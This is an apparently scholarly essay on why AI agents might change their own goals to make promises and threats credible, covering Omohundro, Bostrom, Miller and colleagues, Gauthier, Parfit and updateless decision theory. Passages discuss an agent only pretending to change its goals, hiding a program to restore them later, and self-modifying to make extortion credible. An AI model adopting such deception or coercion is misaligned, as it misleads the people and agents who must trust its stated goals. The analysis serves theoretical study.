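Most theorists of advanced AI expect agents to resist changes to their final goals, the ones they value for their own sake. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. One is to protect the utility function, which scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity and considers it in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive as long as some copy still pursues the goal.

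Take an agent that wants only paperclips and is considering whether to want thumbtacks instead. The argument that it will refuse has four premises:

1. The agent judges the change, like any other action, by the goals it has when it decides.
2. After the change, it will act on its new goals.
3. An agent acting for thumbtacks will make fewer paperclips than one acting for paperclips.
4. Its goals affect the number of paperclips only through its own actions.

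The first premise is nearly the definition of having a goal. The second and third assume that the agent is competent, which seems reasonable for these systems. The fourth is false whenever others can see what the agent wants and treat it differently as a result.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, lists three exceptions to the tendency of agents to preserve their utility functions. All three arise because a utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world. An agent might have a goal about the contents of its own utility function, or it might delete a bulky part that it never expects to use. In the third case, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, an agent could add a liking for retribution against anyone who harms it, even when retribution leaves it worse off, and then show the new function to possible attackers. Bostrom extended the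 idea to promises, suggesting that an agent could make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it had done so.

The addition to an agent's goals can be small. In the investment example, suppose B rewrites its goals so that breaking its promise to return 15 counts as a loss of 16. Keeping all 30 is then worth 14 to B, less than the 15 it has left if it keeps its promise, so B will return the money. A therefore invests, and by its old goals B ends up with 15 instead of nothing.

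Carrying out the threat to destroy A's 10 would leave B 2 worse off, so a taste for revenge worth 3 to B is enough to make the threat credible. B must enjoy harming A only if A refuses, or A would have no reason to pay. Omohundro's avenger only deters attacks, but an agent that can give itself a taste for punishing attackers can just as easily give itself a taste for punishing those who refuse to pay.

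### Three conditions for changing

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the mathematician Olle Häggström examined how far this exception extends. They gave three conditions that should cover most cases in which an AI would want to change its utility function. The AI must expect to do better by its old utility function if it changes, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. An AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would fail the second condition, so the three researchers expect that it would keep its original goals.

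Miller and colleagues argue that an agent can do better by its old goals if it changes them, because the behaviour that is best by the old goals can include the change itself. The condition about doing better is therefore consistent with the fact that nothing can beat, by the old goals, the behaviour that is best by them. An agent that keeps its old goals and only acts as if it had new ones may not get the same result. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot anyone who does not adopt a particular one. Pretending to have adopted it would not fool the scanner. In the investment example, B could sincerely plan to return 15, but A would look at B's goals and see that B would not keep to the plan.

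This answer depends on what the other agents can inspect. If A could read B's policy and B could not depart from it, B could bind its policy without changing its goals. Changing goals works better in situations that nobody foresaw, because the agent can work out what its new goals require even where a list of rules would not apply. Proving that its goals had really changed is a separate and harder problem.

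A good reputation can also make promises credible, but Miller and colleagues point out that the power to rewrite oneself weakens this effect. A person who cheats may lose other people's trust for years, whereas an AI that cheats can publicly give itself a dislike of cheating and start afresh. Because the AI has less to lose, others have less reason to expect that concern for its reputation will keep it honest. Once everybody knows that an AI could make itself honest, its failure to do so counts against it. An agent that would have preferred to leave its goals alone may therefore have to change them to avoid suspicion.

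### Where a change can backfire

Honesty can also be dangerous. In another of their examples, an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI learns which. The attacker stays away if it knows the castle is strong and destroys the castle if it knows it is weak. If it can't tell, it raids the surrounding fields, which does less damage. Suppose that the AI loses 2 if the fields are raided and 10 if the castle is destroyed.

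| AI's payoff | Castle is strong | Castle is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI can lie, and the attacker knows it** | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **AI cannot lie, and the attacker knows it** | 0 | −10 | −5 |

An AI that can lie would call any castle strong, so the attacker ignores what it says and raids. If the AI cannot lie, it will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. Economists call this unravelling. With these payoffs, the AI is better off as a known liar. If the loss from destruction were only 3, honesty would be better, with an average loss of 1.5.

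The trouble comes from combining honesty with the freedom to speak. An AI that had bound itself never to discuss its castles would be raided each time and lose 2 on average, without lying. The silence would have to be binding, because the AI could save 2 by speaking up whenever the castle was strong. An agent that rewrites its goals to win trust therefore needs a more carefully chosen goal than "always tell the truth".

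An agent can gain in bargaining by rewriting its own goals, but if both sides do this, they may fail to agree. Suppose two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. If one of them would rather get nothing than less than $80, the other does best to accept $20. If both have given themselves this goal, neither gets anything. If two agents without the goal would split the money equally, the choice of whether to adopt it has the same structure as the game of Chicken. In one equilibrium, each agent adopts the goal with probability 0.6. They then fail to agree 36 per cent of the time and get an average of $32 each, compared with $50 each if neither adopted it. Miller and colleagues decline to predict how an AI would rewrite itself for negotiations in general, because there are so many kinds of negotiation.

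An AI could also give itself a strong aversion to giving in to blackmail, to deter blackmailers. But it would first have to define blackmail. Someone who insists on $80 when splitting $100 seems close to a blackmailer, someone who insists on $50 does not, and a barista who withholds a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 clearly isn't one. An AI with a crude aversion to paying under pressure might refuse ordinary trades, or be unable to buy off an enemy when that was its best option.

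Pascal's mugging is an extreme form of threat in which the harm is enormous but almost certainly unreal. Suppose somebody threatens to destroy 10¹⁵ paperclips, and an AI that values paperclips puts the chance that the threat is real at 10⁻¹². Its expected loss is 1,000 paperclips, so it would hand over as many as that to prevent the harm. It could rewrite its goals to ignore such threats. Judged by its old goals, ignoring any particular mugger would still be a mistake, so the change makes sense only if it deters enough other muggers.

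They also suggest that a paperclip maximiser that expects to have enemies could make itself hate green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which count as much as any others towards its original goal. This differs from adding a goal to draw threats away from what the agent cares about, because here the agent changes itself in the hope that its enemies will carry out the harm. An enemy who knew the agent's history and wanted to frustrate its original goal would not make green paperclips.

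### When one change leads to another

An agent that has changed its goals once will judge the next change by its new goals. Miller and colleagues show how this can go wrong. A paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and to trust each other they both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to each product. A powerful newcomer that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because under their shared utility function the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips.

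The first agent starts with utility function *U*₁, which counts paperclips, then adopts *U*₂, which averages the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, and then *U*₃, which counts thumbtacks minus paperclips. An example with invented quantities shows how each step can look right when the agent takes it. Working alone, the agent would have made 30 paperclips.

| Outcome | Paperclips | Thumbtacks | Value by *U*₁ | Value by *U*₂ |
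|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance, no newcomer | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Newcomer arrives, allies fight | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Newcomer arrives, allies adopt *U*₃ | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

The agent moves to *U*₂ because 60 is more than 30, then to *U*₃ because 100 is more than 40. It wanted only paperclips at the start, and after these two voluntary changes it wants none.

Miller and colleagues propose a safeguard: the agent should include a clause in *U*₂ that gives very low utility to any further change that would be worse by *U*₁. The agent would then refuse the newcomer's demand, since 0 paperclips is worse than 40. Their January 2020 preprint, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, extends this rule to later changes. An agent with *U*₂ should accept *U*₃ only if *U*₃ protects *U*₂ in the same way, so that every change has to be an improvement by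 all the agent's past utility functions.

The clause is risky because it commits the agent to resist a threat. If the newcomer doesn't learn of the commitment in time, or doesn't care, the result is war. The clause also covers only changes of goals. The newcomer could leave the agent's utility function alone and order it to make thumbtacks instead of paperclips. An agent with *U*₂ would obey, because it would still prefer 100 to 40. The alliance required the agent to be willing to trade paperclips for thumbtacks, and that willingness leaves it vulnerable to such orders.

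The alliance may still have been a good bet, even though the agent lost. If the chance of meeting such a newcomer was one in ten, the agent could expect 54 paperclips from the alliance even if it gave in, compared with 30 without it.

The thumbtack maximiser also has reason to want the clause. Miller and colleagues note that partners will distrust an agent whose earlier self made later changes easier, since it might stop valuing thumbtacks. A rule that every change must pass under both *U*₁ and *U*₂ should reassure them, because a return to pure paperclips would fail under *U*₂. But the rule gets stricter with every change, so an agent that has made many may be unable to make another, however useful.

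The agent would serve its old goals even better by only pretending to change. If it thinks others would detect the pretence, it could really change its goals but first hide a program that will restore the old ones later. The changed agent would not want its old goals restored, so Miller and colleagues expect such agents to spend resources searching themselves for hidden programs of this kind. In the story that opens their paper, an AI that has come to care about people briefly considers destroying itself in case it turns back into a paperclip maximiser.

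Other agents will have the same worry, which reduces what an agent can gain by sincerely changing its goals. In the investment example, suppose A thinks there is a one-in-three chance that B will revert and keep everything. B's promise of 15 is then worth 10 to A, barely enough for A to invest. If A puts the chance at one half, B has to promise 20 and keeps only 10, even if it has no intention of reverting. At two in three, B would have to promise all 30 and would gain nothing by changing its goals.

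### Competition among agents that can all change

Miller and colleagues also describe a hyper-competitive environment in which many AIs compete for resources they need to survive. The AIs all have the same technology, a slight disadvantage is fatal, and they do not coordinate to limit the competition. Each AI gives a fraction *p* of its utility function's weight to influencing other agents, for example by being a trustworthy ally, and the rest to its other goals. Miller and colleagues conclude that *p* will approach 1 if a higher *p* always brings more resources.

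Suppose there is room for 70 AIs out of 100, those with the highest *p* survive, and each survivor spends a share 1 − *p* of its resources on its original goals. If all choose *p* = 0.5, each has a 70 per cent chance of survival and can expect to spend 0.35 of its resources on those goals. If one AI moves to 0.51, it is sure to survive and spends 0.49. A small enough increase is worthwhile at every shared level below 1, so all of them end up spending almost nothing on their original goals. They would do far better to agree on a maximum *p*, but each could gain by secretly exceeding it, perhaps in a way visible to only one neighbour.

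The weak point is the assumption that more weight always helps. A penalty of 16 for breaking promises is enough to make B return A's money, and a penalty of 1,000 would make B no more reliable in that deal. B never incurs the penalty as long as it keeps its word, so it can devote the rest of its effort to whatever it wanted before. Competition might therefore force AIs to become strict promise-keepers without removing their other goals. The conclusion holds only if each increase in weight brings a further advantage, as it might if the temptations to cheat had no upper limit.

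Miller and colleagues also suggest that the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function, though they stress that this is only a possibility. Convergence requires a single best function for survival, and there may not be one. If AIs can be aggressive or passive, aggression does well against passive neighbours but is disastrous against aggressive ones. With the payoffs in the Chicken table, a population would settle at half aggressive and half passive.

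They also think a paperclip maximiser's weight on paperclips would probably never reach zero, because its safeguard would forbid that. This fits badly with their premise that a slight disadvantage is fatal, since AIs without the safeguard would then outcompete the maximiser. An original goal has better prospects in an alliance where AIs adopt parts of each other's utility functions. The paperclip maximiser gives up some weight on paperclips, but its partners take some on.

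### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, in principle, nearly every pairing of an intelligence level with a final goal is possible. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong reading, under which nearly every such pair is possible in any given environment, from a weak one, under which nearly every pair is possible in at least one environment. They reject only the strong reading. They argue that a more intelligent AI will understand more game theory and change its goals accordingly, so a very intelligent AI with powerful neighbours is unlikely to keep caring only about paperclips.

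Bostrom probably never held the strong version of the orthogonality thesis. His thesis concerns which minds are possible, and he had already warned that minds able to modify themselves might not keep every combination of intelligence and goals for long. He gave the example of an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid. The argument is a stronger objection to goal-content integrity, the claim that agents will protect their final goals, though Bostrom had also listed exceptions to that claim, including social signalling. Miller and colleagues accept that most of their cases could count against either claim. They chose to target orthogonality because an AI's decision to change its goals usually depends on how intelligent it is.

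A more intelligent AI may see the benefits of becoming trustworthy, but it may also be so powerful that it needs nobody's trust. Häggström (2020) announced the paper as a closer look at the parts of the theory that need care once an AI has to deal with other agents. According to the published abstract, nothing in the analysis weakens the arguments about the risks of advanced AI.

### Would a selfish person choose a conscience?

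The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked a similar question about people: would a purely self-interested person want a conscience? A blush can expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but someone known to blush has a great advantage in deals that depend on trust. In Frank's model, tastes emerge according to how well they help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) summarises his 1988 book as arguing that guilt holds people back when they would gain from cheating, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so does them more harm than good. These emotions therefore make people's promises and threats credible.

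A blush is evidence of what a person feels because people can't control it. An AI that can edit its goals may also be able to edit the outward signs of them, so it would need some other kind of evidence to show what its goals are.

In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel objected that Frank's theory relies on constrained maximisation, the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that it can be rational to stick to a plan even when breaking it would serve one's preferences better. They consider the criticisms of that idea devastating. Their objection has less force against an agent that has changed what it wants. B, which now dislikes broken promises, returns the 15 because it prefers to. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh, 1991) defended costly retaliation similarly, arguing that an agent could rationally revise its preferences beforehand.

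### Preferences that evolve

People do not choose their consciences, and later research modelled how a conscience could evolve instead. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this "indirect evolutionary approach" in 1992. In it, people act on their preferences, and a preference spreads or dies out depending on the material payoffs of those who hold it. If A can see which Bs have a conscience, A invests only with them. Those Bs earn 15 and the others earn nothing, so conscience spreads even though nobody adopted it for gain.

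Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel showed in *What to maximize if you must* (2007) that this result holds widely. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences away from its true payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents respond. The distortion need not benefit anyone else, as in the quantity market when both owners rewarded sales.

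Also in 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached a more hopeful result by allowing every possible preference. They proved that if people can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no other strategy shared by the whole population would give it a higher payoff. For example, if everybody defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a few newcomers who prefer to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else will spread, because they get 1 against the residents, as the residents do, but 3 against each other. The owners in the quantity market could not choose a contract that worked this way.

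If people cannot see each other's preferences, the efficient result disappears, and a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. In the investment example, A would invest only if at least two-thirds of Bs had a conscience. But whenever A invested, Bs without a conscience would earn 30 and Bs with one would earn 15, so the share with a conscience would fall until A stopped investing.

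Dekel and colleagues also found that even a very small chance of seeing preferences can upset some inefficient equilibria. Suppose A can see B's goals one time in five. When fewer than two-thirds of Bs have a conscience, A invests only with those it can see have one, so Bs with a conscience average 3 and the rest get nothing. When more than two-thirds have one, A also invests with Bs whose goals it can't see, and Bs without a conscience average 24 while those with one average 15. The share with a conscience therefore settles at about two-thirds. If A could see B's goals more than half the time, Bs without a conscience would average less than 15 even when A invested with every B whose goals it couldn't see, and they would die out.

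## Whether a rational agent keeps a costly commitment

An agent with a conscience keeps its promises because it wants to. Suppose instead that B, in the investment example, still cares only about money. It has told A that it will return 15, A has invested, and B is holding 30. No contract binds B, and it has no reputation to protect. By the earlier reasoning, B will keep everything, so A should not have invested.

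B could escape this in three ways. It could remove the option of keeping the money, for instance by arranging for somebody else to receive the 30 and pay A. It could change its goals so that it no longer wants to keep the money. Or it could keep its options and goals and return the 15 simply because that was the plan. The third way would burden B least, since B would need no outside help and would not risk losing its original goals. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent can follow the plan in this way.

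### A ride home and a vial of toxin

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a traveller whose car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The traveller promises the only other driver, a stranger, a large reward for a lift home, to be paid on arrival. Once home, the traveller would lose by paying, and they never knowingly do what will be worse for them, so they would not pay. The stranger can tell, because the traveller cannot lie convincingly, and drives off.

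Parfit gave no figures, but suppose the lift is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the reward is 100. A traveller who would pay ends up with 900, and one who would not ends up with nothing. Deciding on the spot to be honest doesn't help, because, as Parfit pointed out, people cannot decide to do what they know they will not do.

Honesty can be the better policy even if the stranger is an imperfect judge of character. If honest travellers always get a lift and the stranger detects dishonest ones with probability *d*, a dishonest traveller can expect 1,000(1 − *d*). An honest traveller does better once *d* exceeds 0.1.

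The traveller would be cheating somebody, which may affect how people judge the case. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) removes that complication. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and you will receive the money hours before you are due to drink. You may then change your mind and keep the money.

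If a day's illness is as bad as losing $10,000, intending to drink and then drinking is worth $990,000. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be worth the full $1 million, but you cannot plan to do that, because someone who plans to change their mind does not intend to drink. The contract rules out hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, agreeing to forfeit your fortune if you don't drink, and having a hypnotist implant the intention.

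Kavka concluded that people cannot intend whatever they like, because reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it when the afternoon comes.

### Gauthier's case for keeping the plan

David Gauthier thought that you should drink the toxin. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he distinguished two kinds of agent. Straightforward maximisers always choose the act that is best for themselves. Constrained maximisers keep mutually beneficial agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking them would benefit them more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two constrained maximisers who recognise each other get 3 each, while two straightforward maximisers get 1 each. A straightforward maximiser would get 5 by cheating a constrained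 one, but a constrained maximiser that recognises it will not cooperate.

MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the cooperative disposition, because doing so brings the best results an agent can practically get. Second, once the agent has the disposition, it is rational to act on it. The dispute is about the second step, as few critics object to the first, provided that others can see what the agent is like.

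Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defended keeping the commitment by judging a way of deliberating by the acts it makes possible as well as the acts it selects. The usual view counts only the acts it selects. Only someone who would drink the toxin can sincerely intend to drink it, so the willingness to drink is worth $990,000. Gauthier added that most people would agree to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube and a timer set to deliver the toxin, if that would earn them the million. Making up one's mind to drink it would earn the same money without the bad night.

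Gauthier thought it rational to keep a commitment if, and only if, keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had made no such commitment. A buyer who offers $100 for something worth more than that to them should pay, even if they later discover that the seller would have taken $50. A person who promises to attend a trivial meeting, and then realises that they would miss an important job interview, should skip the meeting.

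Gauthier's test gives different verdicts on promises and threats, as the earlier examples show.

| Case | Agent never commits | Agent follows through | Agent goes back on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's reward | 0 | 900 | 1,000 | Pay |
| Toxin | 0 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 | Drink |
| B's promise to return 15 | 0 | 15 | 30 | Return it |
| B's threat, after A has refused | 0 | −2 | 0 | Do nothing |

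By the time an agent has to keep a promise, the promise has already worked, but an agent has to carry out a threat only when the threat has failed, and would then have been better off never making it. Agents who reasoned this way could trust one another's promises and ignore one another's threats. Gauthier made this argument in a paper that also withdrew his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence as rational.

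But Gauthier also noticed that an agent may adopt a whole policy of threatening. Suppose B expects to make ten demands for 5 in its lifetime, and one victim refuses. B gains 45 from the others and loses 2 by carrying out the threat, so it is still better off than with no policy, and following through passes the test. Gauthier ruled out "apocalyptic" threats. If B would lose 100 by carrying out the threat, the 45 from the other nine victims could not make up for it, so a rational B could not sincerely make the threat. The test therefore still allows extortion by an agent that makes many threats and can absorb the loss from an occasional refusal. Gauthier suggested that threats might prove irrational in a world where everybody was fully rational, but left the question open.

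### Parfit's objection

Parfit agreed that the traveller should become trustworthy if they can, but denied that this makes paying rational. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer influence him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though it makes him act irrationally. Parfit called this "rational irrationality".

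Gauthier replied that the man's crazy behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) changes the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The crazy behaviour then achieves nothing, but on Gauthier's view it would still be rational, because it comes from a state worth being in.

In another of Parfit's examples, two people are on a desert island. One has a bomb and has become disposed to carry out threats, even if doing so would be fatal. The other escapes servitude by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats. Then the bomber momentarily forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless the other hands over a coconut. Is it rational for the other person to refuse?

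Gauthier once accepted that it was rational to keep such a commitment, then revised his theory so that an agent need not act on a disposition that it no longer has reason to think made its life better. Parfit then changed the example so that ignoring threats has already saved the islander's life once and a rescue party has just landed. The disposition has made the islander's life better overall, so under the revised theory the islander should still die over a coconut. The test in *Assure and Threaten* seems to have the same problem, since the islander is better off than if they had never adopted the policy.

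Gauthier could say instead that an agent should act on a disposition only while having it is an advantage. That would save the islander, but it would also release the traveller from paying, since being trustworthy brings the traveller no gain after reaching home. Parfit argued that the benefit comes from the disposition, not from the act. Being disposed to pay gets the traveller home, and the payment is an unwelcome side effect. Believing that paying is rational might also be useful, but that is no evidence that the belief is true.

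Parfit and Gauthier therefore agree about what the traveller should try to become, but disagree about how to describe the payment. That disagreement may be only verbal for most people, but it may determine whether an agent that can edit itself at any time actually pays. An agent that accepts Parfit's view has reason to drop its trustworthiness on arrival, so the stranger must ask how hard that would be. If the agent accepts Gauthier's view, the stranger needs to know only how it reasons.

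### Resolute choice

Parfit judges the payment without considering how the traveller got home. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected the assumption behind such judgements, which he called separability in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993). Separability requires an agent to choose, at each point in a plan, what it would choose if it faced the remaining options with no history. A traveller who arrived home by luck and was then asked for 100 would refuse, so under separability a traveller who had promised to pay must refuse too.

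McClennen described two kinds of agent that accept separability. A myopic agent makes a plan without noticing that it will later abandon it. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast before hearing the Sirens. A sophisticated traveller who could pay an enforcer 50 to guarantee the reward would do so and end up with 850. McClennen's resolute agent chooses the best plan and then carries it out, so it keeps 900.

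Resolute choice is therefore better than paying for enforcement, if agents are capable of it. *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of McClennen's book on the subject, sets out the objection that they are not. On this view, people can make resolutions, but when the time comes to act they will choose as if they had made none, and so will do no better than the myopic agent.

McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, denied that an agent acts against its own preferences when it sticks to a plan. A resolute agent does what it prefers at the time, but its preference between two acts depends on the plan they belong to as well as on their outcomes. The traveller prefers to pay because they promised to, although they still value the money.

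This comes close to saying that the agent has changed its goals. MacIntosh openly took that view in his reply to Gauthier. But a resolute agent needs only to give weight to the plan it is carrying out, and it can do that without a standing dislike of breaking promises. Whether people can do this is partly a question for psychology. A programmer could write software that checks its earlier plan before comparing outcomes, but the software would be resolute only if its own reasoning could not lead it to skip the check.

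### What causal decision theory recommends

Suppose an agent is stranded in a desert, and a stranger will drive it to safety only if he predicts that it will pay him afterwards. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act whose expected effects are best. Paying after the journey has no good effects for the agent, so an agent that follows the theory won't pay. The stranger predicts this and leaves it in the desert.

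The result changes if the agent can rewrite itself before the stranger looks at it. Rewriting causes the stranger to see an agent that will pay. This brings the agent 900 instead of nothing, so causal decision theory recommends rewriting. An agent that starts with this theory and expects many such encounters will therefore replace the theory with something else.

The replacement is oddly selective. Suppose two billionaires each make Kavka's offer with a separate vial, and each pays if an accurate scan predicts that the agent will drink theirs. One scanned the agent at noon, and the other will scan it at midnight. At 3 p.m. the agent learns of both offers and can rewrite itself.

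| Agent | From the noon scan | From the midnight scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows causal decision theory and cannot rewrite itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows causal decision theory and rewrites itself at three | 0 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Would have drunk both vials all along | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

When the agent rewrites itself at three, it makes itself willing to drink the second vial, because the rewrite can affect the midnight scan. It leaves the first vial out of its new rules because the noon scan has already taken place and, as the agent sees it, drinking that vial would only make it ill. The noon scan correctly predicted this, so the first billionaire pays nothing.

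The rewritten agent will thus take into account how others' behaviour depends on its own, but only where that dependence arises after the rewrite. The same limit applies to copies. If somebody copied the agent in the morning and it now faces its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two are likely to choose alike. The agent gives this no weight when it rewrites itself at three, because the rewrite can't change the copy. It will make itself cooperate only if the copy can see the change and respond.

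Defenders of causal decision theory can fairly say that the agent makes no mistake at three, because by then the first million is either there or not, and drinking won't change that. Their critics answer that a different kind of agent would predictably have collected it.

### Choosing as if beforehand

Two newer theories aim to describe an agent that would collect both payments without rewriting anything. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. Anyone who predicts the agent accurately is in effect computing the same function, so the agent chooses the output that gives the best results if every computation of the function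 produces it, including those in past predictions.

Under both theories, the traveller should pay and Kavka's subject should drink, as Gauthier also concludes. But an updateless agent goes further than Gauthier in keeping commitments that turn out badly. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer offers to help a neighbour in return for help with the harvest. If neither helps the other, the farmer gets 5. If they help each other, the farmer gets 8 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 6.4. Breaking the promise after receiving help would always give the farmer 10.

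The neighbour gets 9 by working alone, or, by helping the farmer, 10 if the farmer returns the help and 0 if not. If the farmer promises to return the help only if things go well, which has a probability of 0.8, the neighbour can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8 from helping. This is less than 9, so the neighbour will refuse unless the farmer promises to return the help whatever happens.

If the farmer is unlucky, keeping the promise brings 0, compared with 5 if the farmer had never made it, so by Gauthier's test the farmer should break it. The neighbour can foresee this and stays away, so the farmer gets 5 instead of an average of 6.4. A policy covering many harvests would pass the test, unlike a single risky promise. An updateless farmer would keep even the single promise, because keeping it was part of the best policy before anyone knew the outcome.

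Gauthier once held a similar view, under which later deliberation defers to earlier deliberation. He gave it up because it implies that an agent should sometimes carry out a ruinous threat, and he thought it could not be rational to persist in a course that one now knows to be disastrous. In the case of B's ruinous threat, B gains 5 if the victim gives in and loses 100 if B carries out the threat. If only one victim in a hundred refuses, the threat is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 on average. If no other policy would have done better, an updateless B makes the threat and carries it out when a victim refuses.

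Updateless reasoning therefore makes promises more reliable than Gauthier's test does, but it lacks the test's bias against threats. Whether an updateless agent threatens others depends on how it expects them to respond, and they may have adopted policies of refusing to give in.

### Which policy, and how early

An updateless agent acts on the policy it would have chosen beforehand, but the theory leaves open how long beforehand and what the agent should have believed then. The AI safety researcher Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness therefore leaves most problems of this kind unsolved. An agent that fixes its policy early gives others less opportunity to influence it, but it also knows less about them. If it waits, it can choose better, but others may exploit the fact that it will respond to what they do.

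For example, suppose an agent has to split $100 with each of a series of counterparts, and neither side gets anything if they disagree. It believes that 70 per cent of them would accept $20 and that the rest would accept nothing below $50. Always demanding $80 would bring it $56 on average, slightly more than always asking for half. Demanding $80 but settling for $50 with the stubborn counterparts would bring it $71. But once that policy is known, every counterpart has reason to become stubborn, and the average falls to $50.

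The agent might therefore refuse to make exceptions. If it has misjudged its counterparts and only 40 per cent of them would accept $20, it will average $32, and its rule prevents it from learning from the refusals. Its counterparts may reason the same way, and choosing a policy can then become a race to commit first. Under updateless decision theory, each agent should follow the best policy given its starting beliefs, but agents with different starting beliefs can do this correctly and still make incompatible demands.

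Some writers have argued that an updateless agent does not need commitments in the usual sense, because it already does whatever it would have bound itself to do. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, sets that question aside and counts the resolution to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. In the model, two AI agents can bind themselves in stages before they bargain. One might first hand over to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, and put off choosing an exact bargaining policy until it has learned more.

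DiGiovanni doesn't assume that advanced agents will all end up with the same decision theory, or that their policies will be compatible. On this approach, adopting a decision theory raises the same practical questions as any other commitment: when to make it, how others can check it, and whether the agent can later take it back.

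## Commitments that others cannot see or that can be undone

In the quantity market, owner 1 earned 448 only because manager 2 saw an aggressive contract and cut output from 20 to 16. If owner 1 instead sets α at 0.7 secretly, manager 2 expects an ordinary profit-maximiser and produces 20. Manager 1 then produces 26, the price falls to 54, and owner 1 earns 14 × 26 = 364 instead of 400.

If manager 2 expected aggression without seeing it, that expectation would not last. Suppose everybody believes that both owners have chosen 0.7, so manager 2 produces 24. Owner 1 can then earn 324 instead of 288 by secretly setting α back to 1, which reduces its firm's output to 18. Owner 2 has the same temptation. The only stable expectation is that both managers maximise profit and produce 20 each.

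Katz (1991) generalised this argument in *Game-Playing Agents*. A rival cannot react to a contract it cannot see, so each owner takes the rival's action as given and chooses a contract that makes the manager respond as the owner would. The game between managers therefore has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as the game between owners.

The result requires that everybody know that some contract solves the usual problems of employing a manager, such as getting them to work hard, and that the owner and manager have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. When they do, terms that the owner included only to motivate the manager or to share risk can also commit the firm. Suppose manager 1 will work only for a sales commission equivalent to α = 0.7, and the whole industry knows it. Owner 1 then has no choice but to offer that commission,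 which makes the commitment credible. Manager 2 can infer the contract without reading it, and owner 1 earns 448.

### Secret threats

Katz's result is less restrictive when players move in turn. Such games often have Nash equilibria that rest on threats nobody would want to carry out. Backward induction rules these equilibria out, but a secret contract can restore them. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which a player gains from using a delegate even though the other side cannot observe the delegation and the player could have acted in person. The gain depends on whether the player pays the delegate by results or tells it exactly what to do, whether the game is repeated, and how likely the other side is to find out.

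Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, analyse a small bargaining game. A proposer has $6 and offers a responder either $1 or $5. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder acting for itself would accept either offer, so the proposer offers $1. Suppose instead the responder can pay an agent to answer in its place. A tough contract rewards the agent for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a weak contract rewards it for accepting either. The proposer can see that the responder has hired an agent, but not under which contract.

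If the proposer thinks the contract is more than 80% likely to be tough, it does better by offering $5 and keeping $1 than by offering $1 and hoping the contract is weak. If the agent costs $1 in total, the responder ends up with $4 instead of $1.

The responder gains nothing by secretly switching to a weak contract, because both contracts lead to the same result once the proposer has offered $5. But in the quantity market, an aggressive manager does overproduce, and the owner can gain by secretly stopping it. A commitment that others cannot see can therefore work if its maker never has to carry it out, but not if it lowers its maker's payoff whenever it succeeds.

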